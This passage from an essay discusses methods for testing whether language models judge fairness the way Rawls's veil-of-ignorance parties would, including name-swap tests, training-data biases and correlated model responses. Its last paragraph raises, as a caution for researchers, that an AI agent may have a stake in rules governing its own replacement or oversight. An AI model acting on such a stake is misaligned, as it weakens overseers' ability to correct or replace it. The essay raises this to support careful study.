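The last two conditions need more careful definitions. An equal chance of being each person already weights groups by size, so the two conditions differ only if one of them instead means an equal chance of belonging to each group.

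Neuman would also describe imaginary groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, by their size, income, health and exposure to risk. If researchers then gave these groups familiar racial or religious names without changing their circumstances, and a model's choice changed, the model would be responding to the names.

Even a model that consistently protected the worst-off might not be reasoning as Rawls's parties would. Neuman lists three other ways training could produce the same answer. The model might give a rough average of the positions in its training data. It might repeat the views of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote much of that data. Or its developers might have rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion. Comparing base models with finished ones could help show when the tendency arose. But a base model's judgments are also shaped by training, on a selected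 collection of texts that may well include both Rawls's argument and his answer.

Responses from one model can also agree with each other more than people's do. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked people and language models whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor. Claude called them equally likely in all of its 420 responses and GPT-4o in 99.8% of its responses, compared with 91.3% of 402 people. The question didn't involve a veil of ignorance, but the result shows why researchers shouldn't count hundreds of responses from one model as hundreds of independent opinions.

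A researcher could test this with the three-rule example by giving a model the scores for Rules A and B under invented names, without mentioning Rawls or fairness, and then replacing the scores for powerful AI with those for modest AI. With the new scores, Rule B leaves everybody worse off than Rule A does. A model that still recommended Rule B would probably be repeating a learned association between justice and sharing. A model that switched to Rule A would pass this check but might still favour whatever its developers had rewarded.

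Neuman adds that a model may seem impartial only because it has nothing to gain. An AI agent with lasting goals and a role in an organisation could have a stake in rules about its own replacement or oversight. A researcher who used such an agent to test an argument about Rule C would therefore have to check the agent's list of stipulations as carefully as a developer's.
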